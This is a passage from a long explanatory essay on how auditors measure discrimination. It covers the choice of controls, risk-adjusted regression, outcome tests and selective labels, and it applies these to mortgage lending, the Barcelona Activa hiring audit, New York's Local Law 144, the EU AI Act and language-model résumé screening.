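US law has a test for such factors. A neutral practice with an unequal effect can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the employer can show *business necessity*, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, describe three stages:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice affects one group much more than another. In employment cases, courts often ask whether one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the other's.
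2. The defendant shows that a legitimate goal justifies the practice.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a workable alternative that serves the goal equally well with a smaller disparity.

A technology company that requires software engineers to have computer science degrees will exclude a larger share of Black applicants. Grossman and colleagues think the requirement would pass the second stage because the degree teaches skills the job uses. Duke Power's diploma requirement failed because having a diploma did not indicate better job performance.

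Federal agencies retreated from this kind of enforcement in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The opinion would also presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related.

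Other agencies went further and gave up their own rules. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar change for schools in July. In August the Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate-impact cases, saying they exceeded its authority and pushed companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The agency also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw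 its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The statutes remain in force, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, and some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws.

If any plausible link to the job is enough to establish business necessity, an auditor hardly needs data to decide that a factor is acceptable. Under a stricter standard, the auditor has to measure how well the factor predicts good work.

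### Risk-adjusted regression

Ayres suggested keeping a doubtful control in the regression but capping its coefficient at a justifiable level. The cap is hard to choose, and Jung and colleagues estimated it from the data, using a method they call *risk-adjusted regression*. They applied the method to New York City police frisks, which are meant to find weapons.

The auditor first estimates each stopped person's risk, meaning the probability that a frisk would find a weapon. The estimate uses everything recorded before the frisk, including race, because leaving out a protected trait can distort it. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so an estimate of reoffending that ignored sex would overstate women's risk. In the New York data, including race made almost no difference.

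The second step is to compare frisk rates at equal risk. The auditor fits a regression such as

frisked = b(group) + c × estimated risk

and the difference between two groups' values of b is the risk-adjusted disparity. Nothing else is a control. Suppose officers give too much weight to "furtive movements", and they report these more often for Black people. A regression that controls for furtive movements accepts whatever weight the officers gave them. In the risk-adjusted regression, furtive movements excuse a frisk only as far as they predict a weapon, and the excess counts towards the disparity.

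The third step is to ask how much the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong, perhaps because officers saw something they didn't record. In the later version, the auditor chooses a single number, ε, as the largest plausible average difference between true and estimated risk. The accompanying software function, *sens*, then finds the smallest and largest disparities consistent with ε and the recorded outcomes.

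An auditor could use the same method at the firm that rewards unbroken service if the firm had a sound measure of how well people work. The auditor would predict each employee's performance from the whole record, including any career break, and then compare the grades of men and women with equal predictions. If breaks predicted slightly worse work but put employees a whole grade lower, the measured disparity would still include most of that penalty.

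Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. An ordinary regression that controlled for everything recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. The risk-adjusted disparities were substantially larger than 1.2.

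Jung and colleagues estimated that 2.7% of stopped white people were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of stopped Black people. Differences in risk therefore can't explain why officers frisked Black people more. The ordinary regression shrank the gap because it controlled for other factors, such as the location and the stated reasons for the stop. This treated the weight officers gave those factors, knowingly or not, as justified.

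They also tested both methods on simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on frisks. Because the simulated officers didn't match their frisks to risk, the odds of being frisked at equal risk were still 1.6 times as high for Black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. Ordinary regression found roughly equal frisk rates, which correctly indicated no disparate treatment but missed this unjustified disparity. Risk-adjusted regression recovered both ratios almost exactly.

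The method works only when a decision has one clear purpose. If finding a weapon near a school matters more than finding one elsewhere, two people with the same risk are not equally good candidates for a frisk. The auditor can control for distance from a school, but this may bring back some included-variable bias. The results also cover only people whom officers had already stopped, so they don't measure discrimination in the decision to stop someone.

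Grossman and colleagues extended the approach to about 1.5 million stops that California police recorded in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk. Under some policies of searching everyone above a set level of estimated risk, officers would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. These policies are relevant to the third legal stage because they are alternatives to current practice, although a court would want to know whether officers could follow them on the street.

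### The auditor's estimate and the system's tier

This method compares people using the auditor's estimate of risk, which is meant to measure how likely the outcome really is. Comparing people within the audited system's own risk tier is different, because the system assigns the tiers and those assignments may be the source of the unfairness.

At the clinic where nurses score patients' cancer risk and a physician decides whom to screen, an auditor can test the physician by comparing screening rates among patients with the same score. To test the nurses, the auditor has to check which patients turned out to have cancer. If 6% of the Black patients scored as medium risk have cancer, compared with 3% of the white patients with that score, the nurses have underestimated Black patients' risk. A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever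 their group. The same distinction applies to mortgage software that recommends whether to approve a loan.

Calibration is worth checking, but a calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose a lender scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and lends to anyone who scores at least 80%. In neighbourhood A, every applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. In neighbourhood B, half have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, so everyone there gets a score of 70%. The lender could tell the two kinds of applicant apart by checking their incomes, but doesn't. 800 of 1,000 white applicants live in A, and 800 of 1,000 Black applicants live in B.

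| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate at a score of 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate at a score of 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Would repay, at a score of 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Would repay, at a score of 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Approval rate among people with a true 90% chance | 89% | 33% |

An auditor who compared approval rates among applicants with the same score would find no racial gap, and one who checked calibration would find no fault with the scores. Only an auditor who used income to estimate risk independently would see that the lender approves 800 of the 900 reliable white applicants but 200 of the 600 reliable Black applicants.

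### Sicker at the same score

The best-known check of outcomes within a score is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. They studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. Their data were the records of about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

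Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that compared only the enrolment of patients with equal scores could not have found this difference in health.

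This happened because the developer had trained the software to predict the cost of patients' care, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost in both racial groups. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

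*Unabashed Bias* (2021) reports that New York's financial and health departments wrote to the developer on the day the study appeared, citing it. Obermeyer's group also worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. The hospital figures are old and describe one product, but the mistake is easy to repeat wherever what matters is harder to record than something related to it.

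### Outcome tests

Auditors can also use outcomes to test a decision instead of a score. The economist Gary Becker proposed this *outcome test* in 1993. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white applicants, the Black applicants it approves should repay at a higher rate than the white applicants it approves. The test is attractive because the auditor needs only the results of the loans, not a list of legitimate controls.

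The outcome test can go wrong because it compares averages. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank knows each applicant's chance and lends to anyone with at least 90%. White borrowers then repay 95% of their loans and Black borrowers repay 99%. The test suggests that the bank demands more of Black applicants, although it uses the same cutoff for everyone.

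Statisticians call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A double standard would affect the people near the cutoff, but the repayment rate is an average over everyone above it, including people whom any bank would approve. The problem can also hide discrimination. Suppose half the white applicants have a 99% chance of repaying and half have an 85% chance, while half the Black applicants have a 92% chance and half have an 85% chance. If the bank requires a chance above 80% for white applicants and above 90% for Black applicants, both groups of borrowers repay 92% of their loans. The test would show no difference, even though the bank accepts white applicants with an 85% chance and refuses Black applicants with the same chance.

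Comparing approvals at equal estimated risk gives the right answer in both examples. Calibration checks can also suffer from infra-marginality if the tiers are wide, because a tier from 90% to 100% would include both the 95% and 99% applicants from the first example. Camelia Simoiu and colleagues developed a different remedy, the *threshold test*, which estimates each group's distribution of risk and the cutoff applied to that group. They found that infra-marginality had probably distorted an outcome test of police searches in North Carolina. However, Jung and colleagues note that the threshold test's answer depends partly on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions.

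Grossman and colleagues make a related objection to comparing people by their actual outcomes, as the third economist did with patients who had the same true cancer status. In the bank example with the single 90% cutoff, suppose half the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants are in the more reliable group. The bank then approves about 66% of the white applicants who would repay and 40% of the Black applicants who would repay. Grossman and colleagues argue that such a gap is not evidence of unlawful disparate impact, because it can result from the best possible use of the available information.

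Comparing applicants with equal risk, given what the bank knew, is fair to the bank, but it leaves open whether the bank should have found out more. Many of the Black applicants who would have repaid are refused because the bank can't distinguish them from those who would not. If a cheap additional check would identify them, it could count as a less discriminatory alternative.

### When the system shaped the outcomes

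All these methods need reliable outcome data, but the audited system often determines which outcomes the auditor can observe. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an officer finds a weapon only by frisking someone. This is called the *selective labels* problem. To estimate the risk of people the system didn't select, the auditor has to assume that it matches the risk of selected people with the same records.

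Suppose a loan officer asks applicants about their savings but doesn't write down the answers. Applicants with savings have a 95% chance of repaying, and those without have a 55% chance. The officer lends to everyone with savings and rejects everyone else, whatever their race. Among applicants whose recorded finances are identical, 80% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants have savings. Only people with savings got loans, so the loans on record have a 95% repayment rate, and the auditor estimates a 95% chance for everyone. The officer then seems to approve 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants with the same risk, so the auditor reports a 40-point disparity even though the officer held both groups to the same standard.

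The sensitivity test can reveal this error only if the auditor makes ε large enough. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, the average difference between true and estimated risk in this example is 16 points. An auditor who assumed it was at most 5 points would never consider the true risks. The bank could provide better evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would have to accept some losses.

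A *biased label* is harder to handle, because the recorded outcome is wrong for one group. At Firm A, where managers mark every woman down by 0.5, an auditor without an independent measure of quality might use the managers' ratings as the outcome. The first step of risk-adjusted regression would reproduce the markdown by predicting lower performance for women. The second step would compare women with less capable men who had the same predictions, so a promotion process that followed the ratings would pass the audit. The sensitivity test helps little, because it assumes that recorded outcomes are correct for the people who have them.

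More information can even make the estimates worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, 2024) gives conditions under which a model is more accurate without a variable when the label is only a stand-in for the true outcome. At Firm A, sex predicts ratings but has no relation to quality, so removing sex from the first step would improve the estimates of quality. If the label were accurate, Jung and colleagues' advice to include sex would be right. The auditor therefore has to decide how far to trust the label before choosing which variables to include.

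Whether a frisk turns up a weapon depends little on the officer's opinion. Loan repayment is less objective than it looks, because a bank that charges Black borrowers higher interest makes it harder for them to repay, and their defaults can then seem to justify the higher rate. Performance ratings are an even worse measure, because they are the opinions being audited. An auditor of Firm A would do better to have people outside the firm judge samples of employees' work without knowing who produced them.

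## What do audits of AI-assisted lending and hiring miss?

In the United States, underwriting software assesses most mortgage applications and recommends whether to approve them. The lender's staff then make the final decision. An auditor can test the staff's decisions for racial discrimination by comparing Black and white applicants who received the same recommendation. That comparison takes the recommendation as given, so it can't show whether the software is fair.

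### Mortgage applicants with the same recommendation

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) made this comparison in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, using confidential records that lenders submit to the US government. These records include the credit scores missing from the public data. The 2024 working-paper version covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Each went through one of three underwriting programs, which belong to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, the institutions behind most US mortgages. The programs are not allowed to use an applicant's race or neighbourhood.

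| Controls | Black-white gap in denial rates | Hispanic-white gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| The same, plus credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and other factors | 2 points | 1 point |

A study of lending in the early 1990s, which also used detailed financial records, found a remaining gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then to lenders' better compliance with fair-lending law.

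The last 2 points could reflect discrimination or risk that the study's data didn't record. The underwriting programs use some information the data omit, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the programs were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white ones. Since the programs ignore race, this difference must come from unrecorded factors.

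Next, they measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by comparing how often it and other lenders denied white applicants with the same recorded finances. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps between Black and white applicants, with a correlation of 0.63, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that strict lenders apply tougher standards on unrecorded factors to everyone, and that Black applicants fall short of those standards more often. In support, they show that strict lenders did not attract riskier applicants and that fewer of their borrowers fell behind on payments.

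The correlation has another possible explanation. Suppose every lender is a fifth more likely to deny a Black applicant than an equally risky white one. A lenient lender that denies 5% of white applicants would deny 6% of Black applicants, a gap of one percentage point. A strict lender that denies 15% of white applicants would deny 18% of Black applicants, a gap of three percentage points. Strict lenders would have larger gaps even though all the lenders discriminated equally.

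The results for other groups are another reason for caution. The programs treated Hispanic and Asian applicants almost the same as white applicants with similar recorded finances, yet strictness still had correlations of 0.5 and 0.65 with those groups' unexplained denials. Unrecorded risk probably accounts for some of the 2 points, but the test can't measure how much.

### What the mortgage comparison leaves out

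An audit of the lender's staff can reasonably control for the recommendation, because someone else's software produced it. But that software is part of mortgage lending, so an audit of mortgage lending as a whole would be controlling for something the audited system produced. Bhutta and colleagues calculate that if lenders had followed the recommendations, the Black-white gap would still have been about 9 points.

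Whether those 9 points are justified depends on what the software counts. Fannie Mae's program, for example, did not count on-time rent payments until after the study period. If leaving them out hurt reliable Black renters more often than reliable white ones, controlling for the program's recommendation would have hidden the harm.

Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that the regression also doesn't test whether lenders' own stricter rules gave credit score and debts a justified weight. They limit their conclusions to disparate treatment, and say that stricter standards may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. Their evidence that strict lenders' borrowers make fewer late payments would help a lender argue business necessity, but it doesn't test each rule.

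Even the application file may partly reflect how the lender treated the applicant. Lenders often blamed unexplained denials on incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and a survey of borrowers suggested that minorities received poorer service. If loan officers give some applicants less help with their paperwork, those applicants will have weaker files. But Bhutta and colleagues checked one version of this problem and found no sign that lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes more often.

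An auditor can also test underwriting software directly. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment that gave language models real loan applications in which the applicants' race and credit score had been altered. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. If a lender's staff followed such recommendations exactly, a regression that controlled for the recommendations would find no racial gap.

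Chicago Booth reports that the journalist Michael Hobbes ridiculed lending studies that control for credit scores and leverage, tweeting that racism disappears once you remove the influence of every other racist system. The joke is unfair to a study that measures only how lenders treat the files they receive, but an auditor needs a different method to examine the other systems.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

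Bohren and colleagues, whose clinic example showed how an audit depends on where the auditor draws the boundary, offer one. They define three quantities for people who were alike when they entered the system:

- *Direct discrimination* is the difference in how a decision-maker treats members of two groups who present the same information.
- *Systemic discrimination* is the difference that arises because earlier discrimination changed the information they present.
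- *Total discrimination* is the two combined.

At the clinic, let A(r, s) be the share of patients the physician would screen by applying the rule for group r to patients with the risk scores of group s. With w for white and b for Black,

total = A(w, w) − A(b, b) = [A(w, b) − A(b, b)] + [A(w, w) − A(w, b)]

The first bracket is direct discrimination, because only the physician's rule changes. The second is systemic discrimination, because only the scores change.

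Suppose the nurses score 40% of white patients as low risk, 40% as medium and 20% as high. They score similar Black patients as 60% low, 25% medium and 15% high. The physician screens white patients who score medium or high (60%) but only Black patients who score high (15%), so total discrimination is 45 percentage points. If the physician applied the rule for white patients to everyone, 40% of Black patients would be screened. Direct discrimination is therefore 25 points (40 minus 15), and systemic discrimination is the other 20 (60 minus 40).

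The auditor could instead apply the rule for Black patients to everyone. The physician would then screen 20% of white patients, so direct discrimination would be 40 points and systemic discrimination 5. Bohren and colleagues note that both splits are valid and that an auditor can average them. The same ambiguity affects the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

The arithmetic also closely resembles that of a decomposition by risk score. But the systemic part, which would be "explained" in such a decomposition, counts as discrimination here because the patients had given the nurses the same information.

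### The iterated audit

To measure these quantities, Bohren and colleagues developed the *iterated audit*, which extends the usual experiment with identical files to more than one decision:

1. Choose the decisions to examine, and give people in both groups the same qualifications at the start.
2. Test each decision for direct discrimination by changing only the person's apparent group.
3. Measure how the result of the earlier decision affects the later one.
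4. Combine these measurements to find how much of the final gap came from the earlier decision.

The third step is necessary because direct discrimination at two stages can't simply be added together. An internship might matter so much that slight bias in awarding internships greatly affects later hiring. Or a later employer might know about the bias and make allowances for it.

In the first experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to car-industry employers, varying whether the applicant had a typically white or Black name and whether the résumé listed a previous job.

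| | Callbacks for white names | Callbacks for Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would find a 4-point gap. But employers discriminate much more against inexperienced Black applicants, which makes it harder for them to get experience.

To estimate the effect on later hiring, Bohren and colleagues also counted local job openings and surveyed 107 hiring managers. The managers expected 55% of callbacks to applicants without experience to lead to an offer, compared with 71% of callbacks to those with experience. At the median of eight local openings, direct discrimination in the second round of hiring made up only about half of total discrimination.

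A rough calculation from these figures shows where the other half comes from. If each applicant applies for eight jobs in each round and employers decide independently, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would find a job in the first round. In the second, the figures would be 82% and 62%. If Black applicants had entered the second round with as much experience as white applicants, 71% of them would have found a job, rather than 62%. So about 9 points of the 20-point gap are systemic and 11 are direct.

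The order matters here too. If employers treated everyone as they treat white applicants, the difference in experience would lower Black applicants' chances by only about 4 points, because experience affects a white applicant's chances less. The estimate of "about half" is therefore not a fixed property of this labour market. Bohren and colleagues also found that the systemic share was smaller where jobs were very scarce or very plentiful. When jobs are plentiful, for example, nearly everyone eventually gets a first one.

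Their second experiment used letters of recommendation, which are too complex to reduce to a yes-or-no variable like experience. A language model wrote letters from résumés that were identical except for a man's or woman's name. The men's letters used phrases like "independently spearheaded", and the women's used phrases like "reliably developed". Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates for science and engineering jobs. Some candidates had a man's name and letter, some had a woman's name and letter, and some had a woman's name and a man's letter with the name and pronouns changed.

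| Comparison | Women's lower chance of being recommended | Women's lower expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Different names and letters (total) | 28.6% of a standard deviation | 31.4% |
| Different names, same letter (direct) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Women's names, different letters (systemic) | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Nearly all the discrimination came through the letters. The systemic wage gap exceeds the total because managers offered women with men's letters slightly more than they offered men, though that difference could be due to chance.

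Bohren and colleagues also tried the shortcut of controlling for how often the letters used language about ability, leadership and similar qualities. This removed almost none of the gap. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the wording of the letters didn't matter. The experiment doesn't measure how much human referees' letters contribute to the gap, since a language model wrote all of these, but employers who use language models to describe candidates face the same risk.

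### The Barcelona Activa audit

Few auditors get to follow real applicants through a whole hiring process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, did so for Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers using a commercial platform called TalentClue. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
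4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting figures were less equal:

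| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The ratio was 1.010 for vacancies below €15,000. Galdón-Clavell applies the US four-fifths benchmark to these ratios and concludes that equal overall results hid serious disparities.

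But salary band is a property of the vacancy, and Galdón-Clavell says that analysts, not candidates, decided which vacancies to match people with. Women's profiles went to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than that of the vacancies men's profiles went to, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. Comparing men and women within a salary band therefore controls for the result of an earlier stage of the process being audited.

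This could distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose 10 men and 10 women are strong candidates for a mid-salary job, and the analyst shortlists every strong candidate the search returns. If the search returns 100 men and 130 women, including all the strong candidates, the shortlisting rates are 10% for men and 7.7% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.77, even though every strong woman is on the shortlist. If the search returns 100 men and 60 women, including all 10 strong men but only 6 of the strong women, both rates are 10%. The ratio is then 1.0, even though the search has kept four strong women off the shortlist.

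To tell which is closer to the truth, an auditor would need candidates' qualifications and a record of whom the search left out, but the agency's data included neither. Galdón-Clavell accepts that the audit can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts.

Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any salary band. An average can't exceed all its parts, so the salary analysis must omit some pairings or use a different base. One chart refers to the role candidates "applied to", which suggests that some of them chose their vacancies. If so, salary band would partly reflect candidates' choices, as department did at Berkeley. The near-equality in hiring is weak evidence of fairness, since the agency does not systematically collect results from employers.

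The strongest evidence of a gap is the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates, which was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 points in 2022. A plain comparison at the shortlisting stage would have revealed it without using salary bands. The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although they made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. TalentClue lets analysts filter by age and sex, which could explain the missing group, but so could the way someone prepared the dataset.

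Galdón-Clavell, who works for the AI auditing company Eticas, recommends that organizations monitor fairness continuously, possibly with support from independent evaluators. This is sensible for a system whose gap changed so much in five years, but Eticas could profit from the advice, which is a reason for caution about the same audit's argument that narrower and less frequent checks are inadequate.

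### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City already requires one of those narrower checks. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them every year and to publish a summary. The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The city's rules give two formulas:

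- If the tool selects or classifies people, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate.
- If the tool gives scores, the ratio is the share of the group scoring above the overall median, divided by the highest such share for any group.

These ratios don't control for any variables, so they can't hide a disparity by controlling for the tool's own score. The law sets no minimum ratio, although people often compare the results with the four-fifths benchmark.

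Each ratio describes only one tool's output. Suppose one tool decides which applications a recruiter sees, and another chooses whom to interview from that group. If each selects women at 85% of the rate for men, both ratios are above four-fifths, but together the tools select women at only 72% of the rate for men.

The formula for scores, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median, can miss a disparity even at a single stage. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 80 of them are men, women's interview rate is a quarter of men's.

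Audits under this law cover a tool's selections or scores, not final hires. Galdón-Clavell is therefore not quite right to argue that an auditor would have looked at the share of registered and hired candidates in Barcelona and declared the system fair. The auditor would have needed to know which candidates TalentClue returned and which it left out, and the agency kept no record of those left out.

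*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with products that combine a résumé parser, a matching algorithm and a ranking system from different vendors. It may be unclear which parts make up "the automated tool". The law places its duties on employers, but vendors can refuse to help with an audit by citing trade secrets. Some published audits also reported the demographic makeup of the candidates who advanced, but did not compare how often the tool rejected qualified people from each group.

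Compliance appears to have been poor. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers that found published audits for only 5%. Of those audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. This high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the process. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or screen candidates, help decide promotions, allocate work according to people's behaviour, or evaluate performance. According to Galdón-Clavell, the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the main duties for such systems until 2 December 2027.

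Companies that supply these systems will have to manage risks, use suitably representative data, document how the systems work, and complete a conformity assessment before selling them, then keep monitoring them afterwards. Employers that use the systems will have to arrange human oversight, monitor their performance, and tell applicants about them. Public bodies, such as Barcelona Activa, will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

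The act could therefore give auditors much better records than they have now. But it doesn't require a particular impact ratio or specify which variables an auditor should control for. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that monitoring is also hard to divide between companies, because a vendor may not know how its product performs at a particular employer, and the employer may not be able to inspect the product. A system that worked fairly on one company's applicants may be biased on another's.

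### Language models that summarise, score and rank

An employer can now use one language model to summarise a résumé, score the summary and rank the applicant against others. An auditor who compares applicants with the same score will miss any bias in the summary or the score, just as an auditor who controls for grade misses the managers' bias.

Most experiments test a single step. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, tested 14 models by giving each a job advertisement and a candidate profile and asking for a yes-or-no answer on a callback. This captures any effect of the candidate's apparent race or gender on that answer, but not the effect of an earlier summary. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested scores by giving each résumé 80 different Indian names. It found no overall difference between names, though there may have been differences for some combinations of model and job.

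The result can also depend on how the model is asked to decide. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examined anonymised résumés that still contained cultural clues about the applicant. For many models, group differences were stronger when the model scored each applicant than when it compared applicants directly. Fair results in the comparison step are therefore not good evidence that the scoring step is fair.

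The studies that come closest to showing what happens when an auditor holds the model's own output fixed are about summaries and written reasoning, not scores. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) had one model summarise résumés and another decide whom to interview. When the summarising model knew the applicants' names, interview rates differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best-treated and worst-treated of four groups. When only the deciding model received the names, the difference was 2 points. An auditor who tested the deciding model alone would have missed most of the gap. The exact split is uncertain, because the difference between the best and worst of four groups will usually be above zero by chance.

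*Thought Branches* (2025) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to advance a candidate. For each of eight résumés, the researchers sorted the sentences in the reasoning into 16 kinds and ran a mediation analysis comparing versions with a Black woman's name and a white man's name. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the résumés. Controlling for the model's reasoning would therefore remove most of the measured effect. The analysis doesn't prove that the sentences caused the decisions, because something else inside the model could have influenced both.

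A bias can also leave the average unchanged. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. Changing the candidate's name hardly affected the facts in the summaries but did affect the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme cases. In their hiring simulation, these differences made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. If changing the name gets 50 people an interview and makes 50 others lose theirs, the impact ratio stays the same even though 100 outcomes depended on the name.

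Longer chains of models may increase bias. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) describes research by Li, Gao and Wang in which bias grew as text passed from one model to the next, even when the chain mixed two different models. That research wasn't specific to hiring, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

An audit that compares only AI interview scores leaves out anyone whom the interview requirement drove away. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a recruitment platform whose language model interviews applicants and rates their skills. About 75% of those invited did not complete the interview. Recorded characteristics, including gender, explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. But Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview particularly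 discouraged women and the best-qualified applicants.

None of these studies directly tests what happens to measured bias when the auditor holds a model's score fixed. Anyone with access to each step could test this fairly easily, because software lets the auditor observe a combination that nobody can observe with human managers. The auditor can process a résumé under a man's name, then give the ranking model the resulting summary and score with a woman's name attached. The experiment with recommendation letters used the same design. If the model's answers vary between runs, the auditor can repeat each run and average the results.

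Suppose 30% of résumés reach the interview stage when they carry a man's name throughout. The rate is 29% when the name is changed to a woman's but the summary and score from the man's version are kept, and 22% when a woman's name is used throughout. The full gap is 8 percentage points, but an auditor who held the summary and score fixed would find only 1 of them.

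## How should an auditor choose and report adjustments?

In the résumé example, holding the summary and score fixed is the right way to test the ranking step and the wrong way to test the whole process. An auditor can avoid confusing these two tests by working through five steps in order:

1. Name the decision under audit, and the people or software that make it.
2. Put every variable on a timeline, and note who produced each one.
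3. State the question, and choose the controls that fit it.
4. Audit every system-generated variable as an outcome before using it as a control.
5. Report the raw disparity beside each adjusted disparity, and estimate how far unrecorded factors could change the result.

Whether a variable comes before or after a decision depends on whose decision the auditor is studying. A police report is a reasonable control in a study of the prosecutor who reads it, but a risky one in a study of the officer who wrote it. Auditors can rarely tell from pay or arrest data who produced a variable, so they usually have to ask people who know the process.

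To test a single decision-maker, the auditor should control for the information that decision-maker acted on. To test the whole process, the auditor should control for what people had before they entered it, such as earlier experience. If the question is whether a disparity is justified, the auditor should control for an independent estimate of risk or of the quality of people's work.

### Auditing grade before controlling for it

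At the two-grade firm with the $5,000 bonus, the auditor starts by treating grade as an outcome. The managers put 30% of women and 50% of men in grade 2, so women reach it at 0.60 times the men's rate. The ratio is also 0.60 among high performers, with 60% of women and 100% of men in grade 2, so performance doesn't explain the difference. The auditor therefore shouldn't control for grade when examining the firm as a whole.

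The auditor has to examine the performance measure in the same way. If the managers wrote the ratings, the auditor needs an outside judgement of the work. The auditor can stop checking at a variable that was fixed before people joined the firm or that someone independent measured.

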